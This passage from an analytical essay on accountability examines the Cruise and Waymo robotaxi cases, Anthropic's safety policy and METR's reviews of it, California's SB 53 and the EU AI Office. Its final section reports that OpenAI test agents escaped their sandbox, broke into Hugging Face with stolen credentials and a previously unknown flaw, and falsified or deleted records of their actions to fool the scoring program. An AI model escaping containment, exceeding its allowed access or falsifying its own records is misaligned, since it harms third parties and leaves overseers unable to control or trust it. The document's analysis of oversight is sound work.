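According to Cruise's summary, the review concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in the oral briefings on 3 October. Ten months after the review, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The two are formally compatible, since the charge concerned the written record rather than the briefings, but the company's own lawyers had reached a milder conclusion than the prosecutors did.

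Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, had already noticed a limit to the review. Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM as well as Cruise, but the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length and disclosed nothing about GM's (Smith, 2024). The review attributed this to Cruise's independence from its parent. New York's employers and the EU's platforms also choose and pay their auditors, but Cruise was under investigation at the time. The review still contained a lot that was damaging to Cruise, and Cruise (2024) attached it in full to a public filing with another state regulator.

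### What it cost Cruise

| Date | Who acted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California's DMV | Suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver |
| 24 October 2023 | California Public Utilities Commission | Suspended its permission to carry passengers in them |
| October 2023 | Cruise | Stopped driverless operations across the country |
| November 2023 | Cruise | Recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software |
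| November and December 2023 | Cruise and GM | The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | Approved a penalty of $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | Imposed a consent order with a $1.5 million penalty |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | Agreed to defer prosecution for three years, with a $500,000 fine |
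| December 2024 | GM | Stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business |

Cruise's official penalties add up to about $2.1 million. GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, so these penalties mattered far less than losing the right to operate. Cruise also paid the injured woman a settlement of $8 million or more, according to press reports.

Both federal agreements imposed duties on Cruise as well as fines. NHTSA described Cruise's offence as a failure to report the crash fully. Its consent order required Cruise to check its earlier reports, and Cruise added missing details to four of them. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, the order ran for two years, with an option for a third, and required a plan for better reporting and quarterly meetings with the regulator. The prosecutors required a compliance programme and annual reports, and could revive the charge if Cruise broke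 the agreement. Less than a month after that agreement, GM gave up on robotaxis, so there was very little left for the compliance programme to cover.

The crash was only part of the reason for GM's withdrawal. The company cited the time and money the business would need and growing competition. Cruise would have faced those problems anyway, though losing a year to the suspension surely made them worse.

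No individual faced charges. A federal investigator said that the agreement held Cruise "and its employees accountable", but the only consequence for the employees was losing their jobs. Prosecutors credited the company for no longer employing the people it had identified as responsible. So the company decided which individuals were at fault, and no outside forum heard their side. Almost the reverse happened in Uber's case, where prosecutors charged an employee but not the company.

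### Why Cruise had to answer

Uber could not hide its 2018 crash, because a woman had died and the police came. Cruise's 2023 crash was also public from the first evening, but for a while Cruise could control the account of how its car had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. The law on reporting such details had changed between the two crashes.

Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order had required companies with automated cars to report crashes. They had to report a serious crash within a day and update the report after ten days. The order relied on a statute that lets the regulator demand reports and answers to specific questions from anyone. Because the order required companies to describe what happened after the crash, Cruise's omission was easy to identify. If the order had asked only for a "summary of the incident", Cruise's lawyers would have had much more room to argue. The laboratories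 that tested DNA software had that room because their standard was vaguely worded.

How well a reporting duty works depends on the penalty for neglecting it, and Cruise faced a criminal penalty. Giving an agency a false record to influence its investigation is a federal crime. Prosecutors can charge the employee who drafts the report as well as the company, although they charged no individuals in this case.

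The DMV suspended Cruise's permit 22 days after the crash, while the consent order took almost a year and the criminal settlement more than 13 months. Cruise could not operate without a driver in California unless the department allowed it, so the department didn't have to wait for a court to establish negligence, and the company, not the state, lost money each day the dispute continued. A fine gives a company a reason to prolong the dispute, because it can keep operating in the meantime.

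Both federal agreements penalized Cruise for bad reporting, which would satisfy Lindberg's definition, but neither penalized it for running over a woman and dragging her. In acting against Cruise's permit, the DMV objected both to what the company had told it and to the cars themselves, which it considered a danger to the public, as Newsday reported. The DMV's action meets Bovens's stricter definition because it judged the conduct and attached a consequence.

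Cruise also faced the problem of many eyes, which is having to answer to several authorities at once. This is mainly a burden on the actor, but here it also helped the regulators. Cruise gave similar briefings to different agencies, but different parts of the video played, and the agencies talked to each other. A single regulator with a faulty video connection might have taken much longer to learn what had happened.

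### California's bar on Waymo's freeway driving

In both cases, the authorities acted only after someone was badly hurt. California used the same permit power with Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, when there had been no death, injury or lawsuit.

On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from driverless freeway driving under both its commercial permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo may still run driverless cars on city streets and test on freeways with a trained person behind the wheel.

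The department acted because the problem had come back. A spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the incursions followed restrictions and corrections the state had already put in place after similar incidents in May. Waymo had paused its freeway service that month, and in June it filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. It later resumed the service. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this means proving that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo therefore has to submit an evaluation to a body that can reject it and keep the cars off the freeway.

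Waymo already had favourable evaluations. It says its cars have 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers do, and 95% fewer serious ones. It also stressed that the Highway 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). If those averages hold on freeways, the ban may do harm by sending passengers back to human drivers. The DMV's published reasons do not answer this serious objection. But an average over all of Waymo's driving is weak evidence of the risk to road workers standing behind cones, who did not choose to take a robotaxi. The department wanted to know why a fault had returned after Waymo said it had dealt with it, and a good overall safety record does not explain that.

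Permits are an imperfect source of accountability because they give officials a lot of discretion. The DMV has set no date for a decision on Waymo, and the public didn't hear about the restriction until six days after it took effect. An agency could also stop a business overnight for poor reasons, and the company would suffer most of the damage before any court could review the decision. Arizona had the opposite problem in 2018. The governor could end Uber's testing with a letter, but the state had never required an application, so it had no safety plan to hold Uber to and no conditions that Uber might have broken beforehand.

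The California DMV also has no authority outside the state. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars everywhere after California suspended it, and Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well. The companies made those decisions themselves and can reverse them without California's approval.

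## AI companies' safety frameworks and the outsiders who review them

Waymo can't take its driverless cars back onto California's freeways until it convinces the DMV that its corrections work. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, need no such permission to release a model in the state. The closest equivalent to permit conditions is the developer's own safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of danger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar ones. These frameworks were voluntary until January 2026, when a California law began to require the largest developers to publish one and follow it, though the developers still decide what to promise.

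### From a test result to a decision

A safety framework sets thresholds, tests for whether a model has reached them, and the safeguards that each threshold calls for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic tests its models for the relevant knowledge and skills. For models that may have reached the threshold, it promises to block dangerous answers with filters, check the trusted users it exempts from the filters, pay outsiders who find ways around the filters, and secure the model against theft. Other thresholds concern models that could sabotage important work and models that greatly speed up AI research.

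The tests often don't show whether a model has reached a threshold. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model can help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity" when it explained the third version of its policy. Somebody has to decide what an unclear result means, and a forum would want to question that person.

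At Anthropic, staff draft a risk report every three to six months, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with development or release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects a majority of the board. The board and the trust must approve a report only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other developers already create. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

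Most of this is hierarchical accountability inside one company. It can work, but the same people may find a breach, judge it and rewrite the rule. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished some evaluations three days late and that others had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and its new policy extended the time between evaluations from three months to six. Its reasons for the extension were sensible, since rushed tests are poor tests. It also disclosed lapses that outsiders would probably never have heard about otherwise, but nobody outside the company had a say in whether they mattered.

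### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise with two lists. One contains the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do. The other contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following" them alone. It also began publishing a safety roadmap, whose contents it described as public goals rather than hard commitments.

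Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, but can't make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its competitors with similarly capable models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

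Anthropic's main reason was that pausing while others continued might make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. In 2023 it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the test results were ambiguous and persuaded hardly anyone, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that the highest standard of security against state-sponsored theft was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining the later levels loosely, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

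These reasons are serious, and Anthropic published them. Critics mostly objected that it had known about competitors when it made the promise. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to change his mind later. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

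Anthropic lost some credibility, but it faced no formal consequence. Its directors had the best chance to demand more, because the board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors could have refused, and the trust could have used its votes to replace those who agreed. But neither body owes the public an explanation. Anthropic had not yet filed to go public, so it had no public shareholders to satisfy.

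California's new law was already in force, but it gave the state few grounds to act. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. A developer may also weaken the framework that the law does cover if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Soon afterwards, in late April, the trust gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve or reject the choice of reviewers. Another amendment that month made it clearer that Anthropic can pause whenever it sees fit, but this was never in doubt and does not oblige Anthropic to pause.

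### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a risk report covers models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress and the public version leaves out important information. The company decided that its models in early 2026 had not reached that level, so it ran reviews as a voluntary trial. The main reviewer was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research, which found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk. METR released an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to change the public report in response. Anthropic gave an account, a competent outsider questioned it, and Anthropic revised it, although nobody could have forced the company to take part.

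The next risk report appeared on 14 August 2026 and covered the period to 15 July. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also admitted that its filters had not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025, when it introduced its stronger protections against biological weapons, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described this as the most serious thing in the report. A test of the filters would not have revealed the problem, because they could work perfectly wherever the company had switched them on.

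METR reviewed two sections of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered the section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology but kept all its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or cut any part of the review. It did neither, but it is unclear whether it would have done the same with a harsher review.

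Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which serves as an early warning, is a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, provided that AI's contribution to research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

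*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of an Anthropic report with the private version that METR had read. Anthropic acknowledged publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but put the gain at less than double. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

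A difference of 0.03 means nothing when the measurement is this uncertain. Most of the researchers involved, at METR as well as at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July. So Anthropic's conclusion was defensible, but its public wording hid how close the call was. METR could point this out only because Anthropic had shown it the private report, and METR had no power to order a correction. The trust or the board could have asked for one. Outside the company, California's attorney general could have acted if the wording was misleading enough to break the law, but that would be hard to prove about a statement that may well have been true.

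### An assessment without most of its evidence

METR's terms improved in the autumn. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and on 15 October the company announced that a METR team had started work with that access. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

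Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be "publicly accountable for the decisions we're making" but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let experts see the information and report their evidence and conclusions to everyone else. The idea is reasonable, since courts and parliaments handle secrets in similar ways. Whether it works depends on how much evidence the experts may pass on.

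The first big test came on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

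Much of the published case rests on an index that combines many test scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. The threshold is exactly two, so the choice of method could decide whether the company had met it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

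The definition of the threshold matters just as much. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If each used to contribute half and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If methods used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity.

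Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed-up in research work has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra uses a speed-up of two to three times for methods, which requires four to nine times for research work. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she ends up with a factor of about ten, which she calls very uncertain. Anthropic's employees informally estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive.

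A threshold based on researchers' productivity would thus have come much earlier than one based on overall progress. The February policy was ambiguous about which it meant. It referred to compressing two years of past AI progress into one, which some readers thought could mean doubling productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant overall capabilities and said the substance had not changed. That may be so, but whoever defines a threshold has much control over when anyone reaches it.

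Readers could not check METR's conclusion because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material included forecasts for future models and METR's reasons for believing that AI had caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were cuts, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

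Anthropic's reason deserves some weight. Competitors would like to know how a company doubled its rate of progress, and publishing the details might speed up the race that the threshold is meant to warn about. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding evidence that was merely embarrassing, and the public has to rely on METR to notice and object.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR is in a position to object. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. SE Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors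 whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

This criticism is right that METR has no authority over Anthropic. But it appeared in September, and METR has since contradicted Anthropic's public account of its own threshold, which a reviewer beholden to the company would be unlikely to do. Birhane and colleagues would class METR as an internal auditor because it works by agreement with the company. METR had the good access that internal auditors usually get and stayed fairly independent in its conclusions, but only someone with power over Anthropic can attach consequences to those conclusions.

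### A threshold met in a securities filing

Five days after METR's reports, Anthropic declared in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording changed over two weeks.

| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
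| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

The last version based the determination on the company's expectations for future models and its general pace of improvement, not on anything it had seen in current models. The policy allows this because the threshold is met if the company either observes or expects a doubling. The day before, Anthropic had published a safety document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the safety document's assessment concerned a single model, while the determination concerned the company's overall direction.

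Acting on expectations is sensible, because test scores show that progress has sped up only after the research responsible is finished, and a company that waits for proof will be late. But decisions based on expectations are harder to examine. The filing did not identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration, and Anthropic had kept the forecasts, along with other evidence, out of METR's assessment.

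Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company planned ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for suspicious conduct by employees or AI systems. Its risk reports would describe the results and go to an outside reviewer. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further. Its original policy required a pause if it reached a new level without adequate safeguards. Nobody can say whether that policy would have required a pause here, because Anthropic had left the safeguards for its highest levels largely undefined.

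The news appeared in Anthropic's prospectus, and by 12 November Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company must answer to outsiders for its prospectus. Investors can sue over a misleading one, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) can't take effect without the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets. The law therefore gave Anthropic a powerful reason to correct its statements to investors promptly, while its safety policy contained no comparable penalty for leaving the public with outdated information.

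However, this forum protects people who buy shares. The regulator can demand clearer disclosure of a risk, but it doesn't judge whether the company should be taking it. Shareholders will have little influence either, although they can sell if they're worried, an option the rest of the public doesn't have. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

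### How SB 53 makes a promise binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenues above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law leaves the framework's substance to the company but requires it to cover set topics, such as how the company defines its thresholds, how it protects its models from theft, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally.

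The main concern is catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of these risks. It must not make false or misleading statements about these risks or about whether it is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

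Companies use powerful models internally, sometimes long before they release them. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from this internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and informs the office. The act exempts them from the state's public records law, so journalists and researchers can't obtain them by request. Companies may also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, as long as they say what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

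A large developer that violates its framework, or any of these other duties, can face a penalty of up to $1 million each time, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, though a victim, a competitor or a watchdog can send the attorney general a complaint. The sum is small for this industry. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic has $131 billion in cash, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a hundred-thousandth of that.

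*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise and the risks change quickly, so detailed rules could soon be out of date, but waiting could leave the public exposed. California therefore trusts developers to design their own safety practices and gives government a role in verifying their claims. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step and recommends that the state strengthen its capacity for evaluation and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The report comes from people close to the institutions it describes. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic or the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers now works for OpenAI.

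SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification, because it does not require an outside audit and the state mostly depends on complaints, employees and the companies' own reports. The law meets more of Bovens's conditions for accountability than New York's hiring law does, because the attorney general can seek a penalty for what a company did as well as for what it failed to disclose. But the court will judge a company by a standard the company wrote. That gives a cautious lawyer a reason to replace every "will" in the framework with "may" and to put the company's more ambitious promises in another document. The ban on misleading statements limits this somewhat, because it also covers what a company says about catastrophic risk outside its framework.

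### The Midas Project's two complaints about OpenAI

The Midas Project, a small nonprofit that describes itself as a watchdog for the AI industry, has tried to find out how binding these promises are. It has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

The Midas Project's first complaint, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the first of its models to get that rating. The Midas Project said the framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said this model lacked. It admitted that the framework's wording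 was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI's answer has two weaknesses. The company conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range independence, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. It also announced its interpretation of the rule just when it needed that interpretation. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found nothing ambiguous in the documents. But if the wording was unclear, a court might hesitate to penalise a company for choosing one reasonable interpretation and publishing it.

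The second, simpler complaint came in September. In May OpenAI had published a new Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53, in which it said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no tiers in the safety documents for the next three major releases (a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra). OpenAI had assessed the last two under its older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not assess loss of control.

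OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific legal requirements. That description comes close to treating the legally required framework as a guide for regulators instead of a set of promises. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, disagrees. He said the company may choose its own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through". Based on the published facts, he seems to be right, unless OpenAI assigned the tiers and kept them private.

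In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not comment on investigations or confirm whether one existed. No court has ruled on either complaint. If a judge agreed with the second complaint and counted each release as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

So far, OpenAI has answered a newspaper's questions about its framework and chosen how much to say. The Midas Project found the alleged breaches by comparing public documents, so the duty to publish has some use even without enforcement. But the group could not ask OpenAI for the missing assessments, and it has no right to know whether the attorney general did.

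### Government testers in Britain and the United States

The British and American governments have their own experts on frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and its American counterpart is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both test models by agreement with the developers, sometimes before release. In late 2024, they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

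Government testers have some advantages over a nonprofit. They can work with security agencies that know how a weapon is built, which private evaluators may not be allowed to learn. They don't need an AI company's goodwill to stay in business, although they depend on ministers whose priorities may change. But neither institute can stop a release. A developer may go ahead despite a result it dislikes, or decline to take part because it dislikes the institute. An institute can warn its government, which would then have to find some other legal power to act.

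The shortage of qualified evaluators is also a problem. METR has carried out trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and these companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It also works with the British institute, belongs to a consortium run by the American one, and gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office. Each relationship makes sense on its own, but together they mean that several forums may be relying on the same few experts, so one evaluator's mistake could spread to all of them.

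### The EU AI Office

The European Union has gone furthest in giving an outside body real powers. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to document those models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission couldn't penalise anyone for neglecting these duties until 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers began. Its AI Office carries out the enforcement.

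The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and information from a provider. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties, refusing access or giving misleading answers.

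| | METR at Anthropic | British and American institutes | California under SB 53 | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why the company cooperates | It invited the reviewer | Voluntary agreement | Legal duty | Legal duty |
| Who sets the standard | Mostly the company | The institute, for its own tests | Mostly the company | EU law |
| Power over a release | None | None | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
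| Largest penalty | None | None | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

On paper, this arrangement satisfies Bovens's definition better than anything else that applies to frontier developers. The company has to answer questions, the forum can test the answers, and a bad answer can lead to a fine. Anthropic can narrow or end METR's access, whereas a company that refused the AI Office access for an evaluation could be fined for the refusal alone.

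The Commission does not appear to have publicly used these powers to fine a provider or restrict a model by early December 2026. This is little evidence of reluctance, because the powers were only four months old and the case against X took longer than that to reach even preliminary findings. The Commission may also have used its milder powers without outsiders knowing, since it doesn't have to announce a request for information.

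## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The European Commission's enforcement powers were still three weeks away, and no law clearly obliged OpenAI to report the break-in to anyone. A state emergency office, outside researchers, legislators and several attorneys general have since dealt with the incident, with very different powers. The researchers had no power over OpenAI, but they seem to have learned much more from it than the California attorney general did with a subpoena.

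### A break-in that began as an evaluation

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit flaws in software, on 8 July. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking to measure their full ability. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, to contain the agents.

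Hundreds of agents escaped the sandbox onto the internet and got into Hugging Face's servers, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The attack lasted about two and a half days. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that the attackers had been its own agents. They had accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

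In the earlier cases, an evaluation could provide evidence about a system, but in this one, running the evaluation was the conduct that needed explaining. People at OpenAI chose to test these models without filters, judged that the sandbox was strong enough, and set up monitoring that missed the escape.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing on purpose, people would probably call it cyber-espionage and expect an indictment or sanctions. But criminal hacking laws generally require a person who meant to break in, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI did. That left no clear defendant for a criminal court, the most obvious legal forum for a break-in.

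### The four categories of reportable incident

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists four categories of incident.

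| Category in SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without authorisation, and this causes death or bodily injury | Does not fit, because nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Does not fit, because the harm was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage |
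| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The third category describes what happened in July rather well, except for the injury it requires. Earlier drafts of the bill were broader. According to the committee's analysis, the legislature limited some categories to incidents that result in harm in order to address opponents' concerns.

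In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) break the remaining category, the fourth, into three elements and find each uncertain.

The first element is deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. An agent that only used every available means to finish its task might not count as deceptive. In late August, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had put a lot of effort into falsifying or deleting the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. The agents were trying to fool the program that scored the test, and a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that a scoring program is neither a control nor a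 form of monitoring. But the falsified records would also have misled staff who relied on them, so the case for this element looks stronger now than it did in July.

The second element is that the deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording seems to support their reading. ExploitGym tests whether a model can attack an assigned target. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it was not designed to test whether models would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

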